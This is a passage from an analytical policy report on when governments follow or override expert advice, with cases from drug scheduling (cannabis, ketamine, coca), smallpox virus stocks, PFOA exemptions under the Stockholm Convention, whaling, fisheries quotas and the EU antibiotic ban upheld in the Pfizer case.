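Under both the 1961 and 1971 treaties, a government can appeal a scheduling decision to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which also consists of governments. WHO may comment on an appeal but cannot bring one. The Commission's decision stays in effect during the appeal.

The 1961 treaty makes the Council's ruling final. It also lets the Council alter a decision, which on its face would allow a compromise that the Commission itself could not adopt. The 1971 treaty provides for review only of decisions under Article 2, which covers the schedules, so a country apparently cannot appeal to the Council when the Commission ends an exemption for one of its medicines under Article 3.

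Neither treaty provides a way to appeal the expert committee's scientific findings. If the committee misreads a set of clinical trials, the only remedy is to persuade WHO to reconsider, or to persuade enough governments not to act on its advice.

### Cannabis: four years of review and one day of voting

Cannabis and cannabis resin had been in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty since it came into force in 1964. WHO began a scientific review of them on 2 December 2016, according to *CND monitor* (2022). In January 2019 it sent the Commission eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances. The Commission postponed its vote in March 2019 and again in March 2020. It held meetings on the recommendations between the two postponements and after the second. More than 600 experts from over 100 countries attended the meetings on individual topics, according to the UN Office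 on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2020). The Commission voted on 2 December 2020, four years after the review began.

WHO wanted to move THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, from the 1971 treaty to the 1961 treaty. Adding it to the 1961 treaty required a simple majority in the Commission, but removing it from the 1971 treaty required two-thirds. If the first vote had passed and the second had failed, countries would have had to apply both sets of controls. WHO had therefore made some of its recommendations conditional on others, and the Commission wrote these conditions into its voting procedure. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the reconvened sixty-third session* (2020) records that if the first proposal on THC failed, three others would lapse without a vote and a fourth would count as rejected.

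The Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Draft report* (2020) summarises the WHO representative's explanation of the science behind each proposal. The table lists votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| WHO's proposal | WHO's main reasons | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and resin from Schedule IV, keeping them in Schedule I | Cannabis has medical uses, and its ill effects are not like those of heroin or fentanyl-type drugs | 27–25–1 | Accepted |
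| Add dronabinol (delta-9-THC) to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | Its liability to abuse and its harms are almost identical to those of cannabis | 23–28–2 | Rejected |
| Remove dronabinol from the 1971 treaty | Follows from the proposal to add it to the 1961 treaty | None | Lapsed |
| Add related forms of THC to the 1961 treaty, and remove them from the 1971 treaty (two proposals) | Depended on the move of dronabinol | None | Lapsed |
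| Remove "extracts and tinctures" from Schedule I | The treaty already covers them as preparations of cannabis, and the category mixes products with and without psychoactive effects | 24–27–2 | Rejected |
| Add a footnote freeing products that are mainly cannabidiol, with at most 0.2% THC | Cannabidiol has no potential for abuse or dependence and helps with some severe childhood epilepsies | 6–43–4 | Rejected |
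| Add certain medicines containing THC to Schedule III | Nobody could readily recover the THC in them in harmful amounts | By consensus | Rejected because the move of dronabinol had failed |

The Commission voted down three of the experts' eight recommendations. Four others failed because they depended on one of those three, so governments never had to decide, for example, whether the THC medicines were safe enough for lighter control. Counting all seven as cases of governments overriding their experts would exaggerate the conflict.

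The proposal that passed had a modest legal effect. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, subject to all of that schedule's controls, and the extra restrictions of Schedule IV had applied only where a country thought them necessary. But the vote was very close, and the proposal would have fallen nine votes short under the 1971 treaty's voting rule.

### Objections to the science and objections to the change

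Members explained their votes only after all the voting was over, because the online interpretation service was limited. They had discussed the proposals for almost two years, but that day they could not respond to each other's explanations before voting.

Some opponents of removing cannabis from Schedule IV cited health risks. Chile argued that cannabis use was directly linked to depression, anxiety, cognitive problems and psychotic symptoms, and Japan warned of harm to young people. WHO's representative had described similar risks, telling the Commission that long-term use was associated with anxiety, depression and psychotic illness, and that daily users could become physically dependent. The two sides disagreed about how bad these effects were compared with those of heroin, and whether medical benefits offset them. Schedule IV is for drugs that are "particularly liable" to abuse and ill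 effects and lack "substantial therapeutic advantages" over other drugs. Evidence can inform both tests, but deciding what counts as "particularly" or "substantial" also requires judgment.

The vote on THC is easier to explain on non-scientific grounds. The Transnational Institute's *Key questions about the transfer of THC to the 1961 Single Convention*, a briefing from a research and advocacy group, pointed out that the move would bring significantly stricter controls and more reporting, including formal estimates from governments of how much THC they needed. A government could accept that THC is as harmful as cannabis but see no point in the extra paperwork, or object to tighter control of a medicine while WHO was recommending looser control of the plant.

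The roll calls support this reading. Canada, El Salvador, India, Mexico, the United States and Uruguay all voted to remove cannabis from Schedule IV and then voted against moving THC. Afghanistan, Hungary and Peru did the opposite. So many governments switching sides within one meeting makes more sense if they were judging whether each change would loosen or tighten control than if they were voting on their confidence in WHO's expertise.

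WHO's proposal on extracts and tinctures was largely a legal one. The committee argued that the separate entry was unnecessary because the treaty's definition of a preparation already covered these products. It did not claim that all of them were harmless, and they include butane hash oil, which can contain very high concentrations of THC. A government that preferred to keep the entry was disagreeing with doctors and pharmacologists about treaty drafting, on which their expertise gives them no special authority.

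The cannabidiol footnote failed by a much larger margin, although the pharmacology behind it was perhaps the least controversial. Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which had supported WHO on the other three votes, opposed it. The form of the proposal was open to objection because Article 3 provides for adding, moving and deleting drugs and preparations, and a footnote declaring a class of products outside international control does not clearly fit any of these. The 0.2% THC limit was partly a practical choice. The approved epilepsy medicine contained no more than 0.15% THC, but WHO recognised that some countries might find it hard to measure THC that accurately. A government that supported the principle but wanted a different threshold could not amend the text, so it had to accept 0.2%, abstain or vote no.

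An accept-or-reject rule keeps governments from rewriting expert advice to suit themselves, but it also turns disagreement over a detail into rejection of the whole proposal. The Montreal Protocol's parties dealt with a similar problem in 2005 by sending disputed requests back to the experts. Drug control could use the same approach, since WHO can submit a new recommendation, but for cannabis that would have meant reopening a process that had already taken four years.

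Twenty members voted against WHO on all four roll calls, and only Australia, Ecuador and South Africa voted with it every time. General opposition to loosening control of cannabis could plausibly explain the twenty members' votes, except on THC, where WHO's proposal was the stricter one. Members had no duty to give reasons, so it is difficult to tell whether these governments doubted the evidence, disliked the consequences or simply wanted nothing to change. Before the UN's 2016 special session on drugs, the Transnational Institute had proposed that the Commission either lose its broad discretion to reject WHO's advice or justify each rejection under explicit criteria.

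### Ketamine: can governments control a drug when WHO says no?

Most of the disputed cannabis votes left existing controls in place, whereas the ketamine dispute was about whether governments could impose new controls against WHO's advice. Ketamine is an anaesthetic on WHO's list of essential medicines. Hospitals in poor countries and in emergencies rely on it heavily because staff can inject it without the equipment or trained specialists that anaesthetic gases require. People also take it recreationally, and illicit manufacture was a growing concern in East and South-East Asia.

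In March 2014 China proposed putting ketamine in Schedule I, the strictest schedule of the 1971 treaty. WHO's expert committee reviewed the evidence and recommended no international control, concluding that ketamine abuse did not appear to pose "a sufficient public-health risk of global scale to warrant scheduling". In early March 2015, shortly before the Commission was to consider the matter, China changed its proposal to Schedule IV, the lightest.

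The UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that the Commission could still list the drug, provided it took account of WHO's assessment and the other factors named in the treaty. *Scheduling ketamine under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971*, a commentary from the O'Neill Institute, a health-law centre at Georgetown University, agreed. It argued that the medical and scientific matters WHO settles are only some of the factors the Commission must consider. It added that a WHO veto would let advice from an international organisation's secretariat override the votes of the countries that had joined the treaty. The commentary nevertheless opposed listing ketamine, on the grounds that the other factors also weighed against control.

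Campaigners took the opposite view of the law in UNGASS on Drugs' *CND decision to schedule ketamine would undermine WHO treaty mandate* (2015), which relied on the UN's official commentary on the treaty. The commentary refers to the Commission's "very wide discretionary powers", but also states that WHO's recommendations bind the Commission in some cases. According to the campaigners, this includes cases where WHO finds no public health problem serious enough to warrant control. They also read the commentary as barring Schedule I for a drug with ketamine's medical value, whatever the Commission thought of its abuse.

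The text supports each side in part. Paragraph 5 of Article 2, on the Commission's decision, supports the Office of Legal Affairs because it lists non-scientific factors and contains no express veto. But paragraph 4 requires WHO to send its assessment and recommendations only if WHO finds both that a substance is capable of causing harm and that evidence of abuse warrants international control. If the Commission can list a drug without those findings, the conditions in paragraph 4 have very little effect. The campaigners' reading gives them a purpose, but it also makes WHO's judgement of what is "warranted", which is only partly scientific, binding.

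In March 2015 the Commission postponed its decision on ketamine and asked WHO for more information. WHO's committee reviewed the drug again later that year and repeated its advice against control, and ketamine stayed off the schedules. The postponement spared patients the restrictions and governments a vote on how much authority WHO has, but it left unclear whether a negative finding would bind the Commission on the next drug. Any treaty that separates scientific findings from policy decisions, including one on AI training, could have the same gap unless its drafters state whether a negative finding is binding.

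### Routine acceptance and the coca leaf

Cannabis and ketamine were unusual cases. In March 2020, the Commission postponed the cannabis votes for the second time but accepted every recommendation from the expert committee's latest regular meeting (WHO, 2020). It put twelve substances under control: four synthetic cannabinoids, three stimulants, two relatives of fentanyl, two benzodiazepine sedatives and a hallucinogen. In March 2026, it added three more on WHO's advice: two powerful synthetic opioids and another synthetic cannabinoid (WHO, 2026).

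Governments usually followed the experts in these decisions, but that is weak evidence of what will happen when experts recommend something that an important government does not want. Almost all the substances were new street drugs with little or no medical use. The main exception was etizolam, a sedative that doctors in some countries prescribe. No large group of patients, farmers or voters stood to lose from controlling most of these substances, and no government had a settled policy to defend.

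The coca leaf was a harder case, but it never came to a vote. People in the Andes have long chewed coca or drunk it as tea, and the leaf is the raw material of cocaine. Bolivia asked WHO to review its listing in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty. In its first critical review of coca in more than 30 years, the expert committee found that traditional chewing and tea did not appear to pose significant public health risks, and it recognised the leaf's cultural importance to Indigenous peoples. It still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I, because extracting cocaine from it is easy and profitable and the cocaine market is growing fast.

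WHO proposed no change to the listing of coca leaf, so under the 1961 treaty the Commission had nothing to vote on in March 2026, and governments that wanted the leaf removed had no proposal to support. WHO still describes the Commission as having "confirmed" the listing. The experts' advice was in practice final, unlike their advice on cannabis. Countries may still allow traditional uses within their national laws, so the decision did not force an end to chewing.

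The committee's reasoning was within its mandate, since whether a substance can be converted into a drug is relevant under the 1961 treaty. But once it had found the traditional uses largely harmless, the outcome depended on weighing them against the danger of more cocaine. That required judgement about policing and the weight an Indigenous tradition deserves, as well as chemistry. When that judgement favoured the status quo, the accept-or-reject rule gave it more force than "determinative" scientific assessments have under the 1971 treaty.

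### Live smallpox virus

WHO also relies on experts to supervise research with the live smallpox virus, called variola. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member governments, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Only the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector research centre near Novosibirsk in Russia are still allowed to hold the virus. The Assembly has repeatedly affirmed that these stocks should eventually be destroyed, so keeping them works like an exemption that governments have renewed for decades.

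WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, set up in 1999, examines proposals from the two laboratories for work with live virus and judges whether each project is scientifically justified and necessary for public health. The laboratories are expected to obtain the committee's approval before they start, so although it is called advisory, its approval is close to a requirement for individual experiments. Governments, acting through the Assembly, decide whether to keep the stocks and, if so, on what terms and until when. The committee only advises on that decision.

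The Assembly's decisions have matched expert advice only part of the time. In the early 1990s an earlier WHO expert committee recommended destroying the virus by the end of 1993, once scientists had sequenced its genome, and in 1994 it recommended destruction in June 1995. Governments could not agree. In 1996 the Assembly set a date of 30 June 1999, subject to a final decision nearer the time. Some experts had always disagreed with destruction, and others had changed their minds by then. A panel of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 1999 that scientists would need live virus to develop antiviral drugs and some kinds of vaccine. President Clinton decided to keep the American stock, and in May 1999 the Assembly postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest.

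In 2002 the Assembly extended the retention again, without a fixed end date. It said that approved research should be limited in time, and that governments would set a new date for destruction when research results allowed them to agree on one. They discussed this again in 2007, 2011 and 2014 without setting a date. In 2013 most members of the advisory committee thought that researchers no longer needed live virus to develop diagnostic tests or vaccines, but a majority still saw a need for it in work on antiviral drugs.

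The postponements of the mid-1990s therefore went against the advice of WHO's own experts, while the later ones had at least partial expert support. But the early delays can't simply be called political and the later ones scientific, because whether the virus is "needed" depends on how many drugs and vaccines are enough against a disease that no longer exists in nature, and on how one compares the risk of an escape with the risk of a future attack. Advances in DNA synthesis have complicated that comparison. In 2015, a group of experts advising WHO concluded that technology had made it possible to recreate the virus, so destroying the two known stocks would no longer remove the danger of its return. That conclusion can support continued study of live virus, or the view that the stocks are less valuable than they were.

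The advisory committee may also be biased, because people who understand variola well enough to judge a research proposal often work on related viruses, and some may be quicker than an outsider to see the research as worthwhile. The Assembly's control over retention partly guards against this. But its resolutions are not legally binding, and both governments that hold the virus have wanted to keep it. A vote for immediate destruction might have shown that the Assembly had little power to enforce it.

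The 2002 decision also changed what happens when governments fail to agree. Under the 1999 resolution, permission to keep the stocks was due to expire, so supporters of retention had to win another extension. Under the 2002 decision, the stocks remain until governments agree on a date for destroying them, so those who want destruction have to secure agreement. For methyl bromide, the burden stayed on the users, because each exemption covered a limited period and a country that wanted another had to apply again.

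## Other treaties: cases and counts of governments departing from expert advice

Governments also make the final decision on exemptions under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants. These are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly, travel long distances, and build up in animals and humans.

The convention's Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, whose members the parties appoint, studies each proposed chemical in three stages. It first checks whether the chemical meets the convention's criteria, then assesses the danger, and finally considers how to control the chemical and which uses might need an exemption. The Conference of the Parties, where the governments meet, must take "due account" of the committee's recommendations and decide "in a precautionary manner", but neither phrase obliges it to agree with the committee.

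Unlike the exemptions for methyl bromide, these are open to every party. The conference creates an exemption for a type of use, and any party can then register for it by notifying the secretariat, even if another government won the exemption for its own industry. Most exemptions end five years after the ban takes effect, unless the conference extends them.

### PFOA in 2019

In 2015 the European Union proposed a ban on PFOA, a chemical used in making non-stick cookware, water-repellent textiles and fire-fighting foam. The Stockholm Convention Secretariat's *Recommendation by the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee to list perfluorooctanoic acid* (2018) reports that the committee recommended several exemptions in 2017 and asked governments and companies for more information about other uses. A year later the committee rejected exemptions for some of those uses, including two that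 came up again at the conference.

One was the use of PFOA in membranes for medical textiles and for filtering water and industrial waste. The committee found several alternatives, some already in use, and said that nobody had identified an application that needed PFOA's type of chemistry. The other was spare parts for cars. The committee had received no conclusive information on which parts needed PFOA, how much they contained, or how long a switch would take.

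The conference met in Geneva in spring 2019. The table compares the committee's advice with the final text, which appears in the United Nations' *2019 Amendments to Annexes A and B to the Stockholm Convention* (2019).

| Use of PFOA | Committee's advice | Conference's decision | Who asked for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic film, protective clothing for workers, invasive and implantable medical devices, and one step in making certain medicines | Exempt | Exempt | – |
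| Photolithography and etching in chip-making | Exempt | Exempt | – |
| Chip-making plants and parts with PFOA residues, and upkeep of older equipment | Exempt | No exemption | – |
| Fire-fighting foam in installed systems | Exempt, on strict conditions | Exempt, on looser conditions | – |
| Membranes for medical textiles and filters | No exemption | Exempt | EU, at least for medical textiles |
| Industrial heat exchangers and sealants | Not among its recommendations | Exempt | Probably China |
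| High-voltage cables | Not assessed | Exempt | Iran |
| O-rings, belts and plastic accessories for car interiors | No exemption for car spare parts | Exempt | Iran |

The conference was therefore stricter than the committee on chip-making and more lenient on most of the other points where they differed. The committee wanted to ban any use of the foam in testing and, by the end of 2022, to restrict the foam to sites that could contain all releases. The conference allowed testing if no foam escaped, and extended the 2022 deadline to 2025 for countries that lacked the capacity to meet it.

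Iran made its two requests on 3 May, the day the conference adopted the decision. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 April* (2019), the EU pointed out that the committee had assessed the car parts but not the cables. Norway wanted to adopt the text without Iran's additions. Switzerland accepted them as a compromise but said the conference should not encourage such late requests, because the committee should be able to review them all. After short private talks, the parties narrowed the wording from industrial cables to high-voltage ones and from the automotive industry to car interiors, and adopted it. Norway and Ghana complained of a "tendency" to ask for exemptions at the conference itself.

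The EU, which had proposed the ban, also asked for an exemption for medical textiles. The Health and Environment Alliance's *Civil Society condemns the EU's conduct* (2019), a statement from campaign groups, objected that the request went against the committee's advice and that safer alternatives were widely available. EU law already exempted the membranes used in these textiles until 2023 because of doubts about how well the alternatives performed. In the industry magazine C&I's *Fluorochemicals under fire* (2019), the European Commission replied that the committee had declined the exemption only for lack of detailed information, and that the conference had adopted a narrower version than the one the committee assessed.

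This defence is partly right. In 2017 the committee wrote that suitable alternatives to PFOA in these membranes might not yet exist, so the question was closer than the campaigners suggested. But by 2018 the committee was not only missing information, as it also reported that some alternatives met regulatory requirements and were in use. The wording on membranes became narrower, but the same entry in the final text covers heat exchangers and sealants, which the committee had not recommended. C&I lists China, the EU and Iran as beneficiaries of the additions, so these two uses were probably added for China.

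The conference overrode the committee on membranes and car parts. On cables, the committee made no recommendation because Iran had bypassed it. Bypassing may be the more serious problem for an advisory system. When governments override advice, they have an expert assessment to consider, and others can cite it to criticize their decision. With the cables, the parties had only Iran's account of its needs and a few hours to consider it.

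### Who used the additions

The Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* gives some idea of which governments wanted the additions in practice. The EU, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Viet Nam registered for the entry that covers membranes, heat exchangers and sealants. Norway had opposed Iran's late request but used the exemption the EU had obtained. South Korea and Viet Nam also registered for cables and car interiors, and Argentina registered for car interiors.

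China and Iran do not appear in the register. They may not have needed an exemption, because a new ban binds some parties only after they ratify it. They may also have stopped using PFOA in these products. At the 2019 meeting, the FluoroCouncil, an industry association, said that manufacturers no longer used PFOA to make the products on the exemption list.

The additions were fairly short-lived for the countries that did register. The PFOA ban took effect for most parties in December 2020. The EU, Norway and the United Kingdom gave up the membrane exemption in July 2023, well before the usual five years had passed.

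Countries did not have to prove much to register. Argentina registered for fire-fighting foam in case some old installation still contained it, although the country appeared not to import or use it. It registered for medical devices because its health ministry did not know whether any contained PFOA. South Korea gave the same explanation for all nine types of use, so its explanation for car parts was partly about fire-fighting foam. Only Japan estimated a quantity, so, unlike with methyl bromide, nobody can work out how much extra use the governments' additions allowed.

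### Other decisions on chemicals

The conference followed the committee's advice on the other two chemicals it dealt with in 2019. It banned dicofol, a pesticide, without exemptions, and cut the permitted uses of PFOS, a relative of PFOA, to the three the committee had recommended keeping. China asked for permission to use PFOS in fire-fighting foam with no time limit, but got only a time-limited one.

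The parties also did not change the committee's standards. Russia proposed changing the convention's rules for listing chemicals and wanted a guideline for judging whether a chemical is persistent when reliable data are missing. The EU, Japan, Canada, the African countries and many others opposed the proposals, and the parties suspended the discussion. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments had rewritten their committee's working methods in some detail. Stockholm's parties made exceptions to particular recommendations, which probably does less lasting damage to an expert body than changing how it reaches its conclusions.

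In 2023 the parties agreed to eliminate three more chemicals: the pesticide methoxychlor, the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus, and UV-328, which protects plastics from ultraviolet light. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reports that the last two received exemptions for certain equipment, lasting until 2041 for medical devices and until 2044 for other uses. These exemptions last far longer than the usual five years, but that does not necessarily mean the parties overrode the committee's advice. Agence Europe's *Persistent organic pollutants, Swedish Presidency prepares EU position for COP11* (2023) reports that the EU's draft position was to support eliminating Dechlorane Plus with the exemptions the committee had recommended, and that its position on UV-328 was similar.

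In 2025, the parties again made late additions when they listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals. For one group, the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) records that the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Pakistan and several other parties supported the committee's list of exemptions. For the other group, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, Earth Negotiations Bulletin later reported that the conference added two exemptions the committee had never examined, one for pyrotechnic devices for defence and one for fire-resistant coatings for space and defence equipment. The committee is now to review whether anyone needs them, but the conference will not receive its recommendation until 2031, about six years after the decision.

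In Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, Giulia Carlini argued that governments were undermining the committee's scientific recommendations by adding exemptions it had not discussed. This is a fair criticism of the procedure, but it does not show that the defence exemptions were wrong. Governments may well have information about military equipment that they would not share with an international committee. If so, the committee may also lack that information when it reviews the exemptions.

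### Whaling: a decision stricter than the scientists' advice

In all these cases except chip-making, governments allowed more than their experts had advised. The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments, allowed less. It adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, which took effect in 1986. Meanwhile, its Scientific Committee worked on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales a fleet could safely catch if whaling resumed.

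The Commission had required this procedure to keep whale populations from falling below a chosen level, keep catch limits reasonably stable from year to year, and allow the highest catch that could continue indefinitely. The scientists tested it in computer simulations. Supporters of limited whaling argued that some populations could easily sustain it, including Antarctic minke whales, then estimated at about 750,000.

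In 1993 the committee's roughly one hundred scientists unanimously recommended the procedure, but the Commission did not adopt it. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. In his letter to the Commission's secretary, quoted in The Independent, he wrote that the future of work the Commission had awaited for years "was left in the air". He asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous recommendations "with contempt", and said that morale was lower than ever. He believed the Commission's reasons were political and had nothing to do with science.

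*Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader's letter in the same newspaper, The Independent, defended the Commission. The writer asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate it, and argued that the committee's simulations had convinced no one outside the committee that whalers could hunt sustainably. The Commission also had to settle questions such as whether whalers could kill whales humanely and what kind of international observers would stop fleets from exceeding their quotas.

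The two sides were partly arguing about different decisions. The Commission had legitimate reasons to keep the moratorium, because a method for calculating safe catches cannot settle whether killing whales is cruel or whether crews will report honestly. Those concerns were much weaker reasons for refusing to adopt the procedure itself, since governments could accept it as the best available method and still allow no whaling. The doubt about the simulations was a scientific objection, and because the committee had been unanimous, it deserved a scientific answer on that point.

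A year later the Commission separated the two decisions. It adopted the procedure in 1994, under strong pressure from the United States, but kept the moratorium until the parties could agree on a wider scheme with rules on matters such as observers. *Whales for missiles* (1994), an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, suggested that the moratorium might end within a year. But Hansard (1995) records that the British government told Parliament in June 1995 that there had been little progress on the scheme. The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) shows that 37 of its 49 members were still discussing the outstanding issues in October 2002.

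Hammond's supporters could reasonably suspect that some governments never meant to finish. The UK Government's policy paper *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples. No finding about safe catches could change that position. A government is entitled to hold it, but scientists would want to know before spending years on a procedure whether their answer could affect the decision.

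### Measured rates

Individual disputes do not show how often governments depart from advice. Researchers have tried to measure this where political bodies make many similar decisions. In the three best-known examples, governments or their appointees decide on requests or limits after a technical assessment, though none of the three concerns exemptions from a ban.

The simplest count comes from European fisheries. Each year EU ministers set total allowable catches, which limit how much of each fish stock fleets may land, after receiving recommendations from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific organisation. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and Villasante, 2016) compared the ministers' limits for 2001 to 2015 with the ICES advice. On average, ministers set seven out of ten limits above the advice, according to a FishSec news item on the study,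 *New Economics Foundation analyses fishing quota decisions* (2015). The ministers meet in private, so outsiders cannot easily see which country pressed for which increase. The researchers therefore looked at which countries received the excess quotas.

LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) gives later figures, for 2016, drawn from the same group's database. Ireland and Spain exceeded the advice by the most, with quotas 26% and 24% above it. These percentages cannot be compared with the earlier seven in ten to show a trend, because they measure how far quotas exceeded the advice, not how many limits did. The European Commission separately counted 36 stocks in 2016, the same number as in 2015, with quotas in line with the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest catch that fishers can keep taking without running down the stock.

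EU law explains some of the excess. It required sustainable limits by 2015 "where possible" and for all stocks by 2020 at the latest, so ministers had some legal discretion to reduce catches gradually. That can't account for the whole fifteen years, but a limit above the advice did not always breach the ministers' own rules.

Countries nominate sites for UNESCO's World Heritage List, expert advisory bodies evaluate them, and a committee of governments decides which to list. Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues (2016), in *The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making*, built a dataset from the summary records of the committee's sessions from 2003 onwards. The records include members' statements as well as the committee's decisions, so the researchers could test which relationships between countries made a member more likely to speak in favour of a site.

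In a summary of the study, Bertacchini reports that members were less likely to speak in support of a nominating country if they were culturally close to it or were its former colonies, so favouritism between friendly countries does not explain all of the results. He concludes that the debates had become about as politicised as those in other international bodies. The results are good evidence that members considered more than the merits of the sites, but less direct evidence about overrides, because a member can make a political speech in favour of a site that the experts also recommended.

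The third study concerns the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits that their owners could sell. An Executive Board approved the methods for calculating the cuts and decided which projects qualified. Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa analysed about 250 methods and 1,000 projects statistically in *UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects in developing countries* (2008). They published the work in the journal *Public Choice* as *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects* (2009).

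Both formal quality and politics influenced the Board's decisions. A project had a better chance of approval if a country involved in it had a member on the Board. Political influence was clearest in decisions on individual projects, which the Board made much less transparently than decisions on methods. The Board also became stricter over time.

Secrecy is a plausible reason for the difference between projects and methods, but there are others. Many countries can use an approved method, whereas a project benefits only a few, so Board members have more to gain by defending a project from their own country. Countries with a seat may also have learned what the Board wanted and prepared better applications. The researchers took formal quality into account, but formal criteria don't capture everything that makes an application good.

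Gehring et al. (2009), in *Making an administrative trustee agent*, compare the Board to an independent regulatory agency because governments had given it nearly all the approval decisions. Members of such a board may still favour their own countries. If they do, moving decisions from a conference of governments to a specialised board does not by itself remove national interests from those decisions.

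### What the counts cannot show

An override rate depends heavily on what the researcher counts. In 2019 the Stockholm conference dealt with three chemicals and departed from its experts' advice on one, PFOA. It created nine exemptions for PFOA, three of which went beyond the advice, and one of those covered several different products. It also dropped some uses that the experts had wanted to exempt. All of these figures are accurate, but none measures the amount of PFOA involved. The fisheries count has a similar weakness, since a limit slightly above the advice counts the same as one far above it.

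The voting rule also affects the measured rate at which governments reject expert advice. The Rotterdam Convention, a sister treaty to Stockholm, regulates trade in hazardous chemicals, and its parties usually decide by consensus. By 2019 they had all agreed that several substances, including chrysotile asbestos and the pesticide carbosulfan, met every criterion for listing, but had not reached consensus on listing them. A researcher would record each case as a rejection of expert advice, although most governments may have wanted to follow it. The cannabis proposals that lapsed without a vote would similarly inflate a count.

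A low rate of departure can be misleading if experts anticipate what governments will accept. Suppose experts think a use should end but expect a large country to insist on it. They may recommend a five-year exemption to keep their influence, and the governments may then agree. The record would show agreement, though politics had decided the outcome before the vote. The committee's advice on PFOA in fire-fighting foam shows how difficult this is to detect. The committee wrote that continued use was inconsistent with the convention's aims, but it still recommended an exemption for foam in installed systems, citing the cost of an immediate ban and the risk of having no suitable foam for fuel fires. It had a duty to consider such costs, so the recommendation does not prove that it was trying to please anyone, and an outsider would see the same text either way.

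Experts can also have interests of their own. *Toward a political economy of World Heritage* (Bertacchini and Saccone, 2012), an earlier statistical study, found evidence that both states and experts used their influence in the selection of sites to gain benefits, a practice known as rent-seeking. Where that happens, expert advice may reflect the experts' own interests, and a government that overrides it may be correcting a bias.

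Averages also hide the cases that matter most, since routine advice, like WHO's on new street drugs, rarely meets powerful opposition. A government that follows 95 routine recommendations and rejects all five that would cost an important industry a lot of money has an override rate of 5% but no real respect for advice. Famous disputes, on the other hand, make overrides seem more common than they are. Newspapers reported on Hammond's resignation, but few people hear about the meetings where a committee's proposal passes without comment. The best test would compare how governments treat advice when the stakes are equally high, and none of these studies was designed for that.

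Finally, a government may have good non-technical reasons to depart from advice, such as jobs, cruelty or the danger of cheating. A fisheries minister who allows a slightly larger catch than advised so that a port can adjust over three years may be making a reasonable choice, but one who does so every year for fifteen years probably isn't. A count that records only the advice and the decision would treat both ministers alike in any single year. Judging them would also require knowing their reasons and the state of the stock some years later.

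## Findings that governments can reject only with reasons or a set majority

The Stockholm parties could add an exemption for car interiors in an afternoon because nobody could require them to give reasons. Under European Union law, an EU institution that departs from scientific advice must give reasons, and a court can annul its decision if they are too weak. Deep-sea mining uses a *reversed vote*, in which the experts' recommendation takes effect unless a set majority of governments rejects it. Reversed votes have also applied to trade rulings and EU budget fines, which aren't exemptions, and in both fields governments with a great deal to lose put the rule under pressure.

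### A ban against the scientists' advice

For about 30 years, European farmers fed pigs and poultry the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Doctors did not prescribe it, but they used, or hoped to use, related drugs. The fear was that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make those drugs useless. Denmark banned virginiamycin and sent its evidence to the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012), the Commission consulted its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which reported in July 1998 that Denmark had supplied no new evidence of a threat to human medicine and that the data did not justify an immediate ban.

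The Commission nevertheless proposed suspending virginiamycin and three other antibiotics across the EU. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1998), the suspension would start on 1 January 1999, member states could delay it by six months, and the EU would re-examine it before the end of 2000 in light of monitoring on farms. A committee of national officials did not produce the necessary majority, so the proposal went to the Council of member states' ministers, which adopted it on 17 December 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin according to *Precautionary Principle*, a case note in the German Law Journal, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The court refused on 11 September 2002 (press notice in Times Higher Education, *Pfizer Animal Health SA v Council of the European Union*, 2002).

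The Council had argued that SCAN advised the Commission, so its opinion did not limit what ministers could do. The court disagreed because the ministers had relied on the Commission's assessment, which was based partly on SCAN's work. They could disregard the opinion only if they gave specific reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". In practice they needed other scientific evidence of similar quality, which the court found they had.

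The judges also made clear that the scientists should not make the decision, since "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". They checked whether the Council had distorted SCAN's findings and whether the evidence as a whole could support a ban. Paskalev thought the ban only narrowly survived the court's review. The judgment ran to 519 paragraphs, compared with about 50 for an earlier ruling on a comparable dispute.

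SCAN and the Council could both have been reasonable. Scientists normally wait for good evidence before asserting that an effect exists, but a minister has to decide whether to act before that evidence is available. The court allowed the ministers to consider how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible. SCAN's statement that the data did not "justify" Denmark's ban was partly a judgement about how much risk to accept.

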